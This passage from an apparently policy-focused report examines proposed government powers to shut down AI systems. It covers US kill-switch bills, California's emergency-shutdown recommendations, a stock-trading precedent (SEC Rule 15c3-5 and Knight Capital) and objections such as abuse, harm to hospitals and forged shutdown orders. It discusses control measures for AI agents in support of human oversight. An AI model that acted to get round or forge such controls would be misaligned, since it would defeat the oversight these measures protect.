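The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before any harm occurred, but the bill's power is aimed more at development than at systems already in use.

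Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the normal vote if no senator objects. Senator Rand Paul objected that the mandate was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection blocked the attempt but did not defeat the bill.

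Two days later, Newsom signed an executive order that returned to the idea he had vetoed. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not require any company to install a switch. The officials and experts recommended that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. From 7 December 2026, legislators can introduce bills to enact these recommendations, but California does not have this power today.

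A proposed amendment in Britain deals with shutting down data centres, which current AI laws don't cover. Shutting down a data centre would be a blunt measure, because it would also stop every other customer's work in the building.

### A precedent from stock trading

American stock-market regulation requires the broker that connects a customer's trading program to an exchange to block certain orders. Brokers used to let some customers' programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, sometimes without checking them first. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block those that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake.

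These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may still use another company's technology if that company is independent of the customer whose orders the technology checks. The broker must be able to set and change the limits itself, and it remains responsible if the technology fails. It may assign certain regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the end client better, but it can't hand over the financial limits. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

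Most of this would suit the furniture maker's gateway. The company could rent the software, but only its own employees should be able to raise a spending limit or reopen the gateway after a stop. The software should not come from company A or B, since it has to restrain their models. A check for repetition could also catch an order the agent places again after a restart.

The rule works partly because exchanges accept orders only through regulated firms, but an AI purchasing agent can email any supplier. A similar rule for AI agents would need its own checkpoint, such as a requirement that banks accept an agent's payments only through a gateway that the agent's operator controls. It would also burden a furniture maker more than a broker with compliance staff.

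Even brokers don't always have controls that work. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Its staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers that were working properly. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls under this rule. A legal duty to have a stop therefore needs to include realistic drills.

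### Objections to public shutdown powers

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes or to silence a service. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can answer that officials would not shut systems down themselves. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out each order and that the department would get no direct access to its servers. The department would also have to report each order to Congress, and the company could appeal.

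These protections are rather weak. A company that received an order on a Monday would have until Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have another five days to respond. The order would stay in force throughout, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

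California's recommendations are more careful. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. A court could suspend the order in the meantime. Perez would also require written reasons and a short expiry date, after which the government would have to show again that the order was necessary. Having no statute is also risky, because governments may improvise, as the US government did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

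Stopping a widely used model could also interrupt hospitals, banks and utilities. The US bill's high thresholds offer them limited protection, because even a small hospital's software may depend on one of the largest models. The bill would have the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving work to a backup system or an earlier version. Perez goes further and proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI system, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. He finds no such duty in current law. Without this duty, officials might have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and cutting off an essential service.

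A shutdown mechanism is also a target for attackers, who could forge an order or break into the system that carries it out. Leaving the switches with separate companies avoids creating a single switch that would stop everything, but each company's switch still needs protection. Perez recommends that the recipient verify who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to require the particular step. The check should run independently of the agent. The US bill's text does not require anyone to authenticate orders, although the department could add that requirement in its rules.

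None of these powers can recall a model that people have already downloaded. SB 1047 covered only copies under the developer's control, and the US bill covers only companies that offer a model as a service or in a similar way. A supporter could reply that many users run large downloadable models on rented computers. Perez therefore proposes emergency orders to computing companies, model hosts and the gateways that carry agents' requests. Such orders could stop a downloaded model on cloud C without involving its developer, but they would be much harder to enforce against someone running the model on their own machines, especially abroad. In that case, the bank and the suppliers could still refuse the agent's instructions if they could tell which ones came from it.
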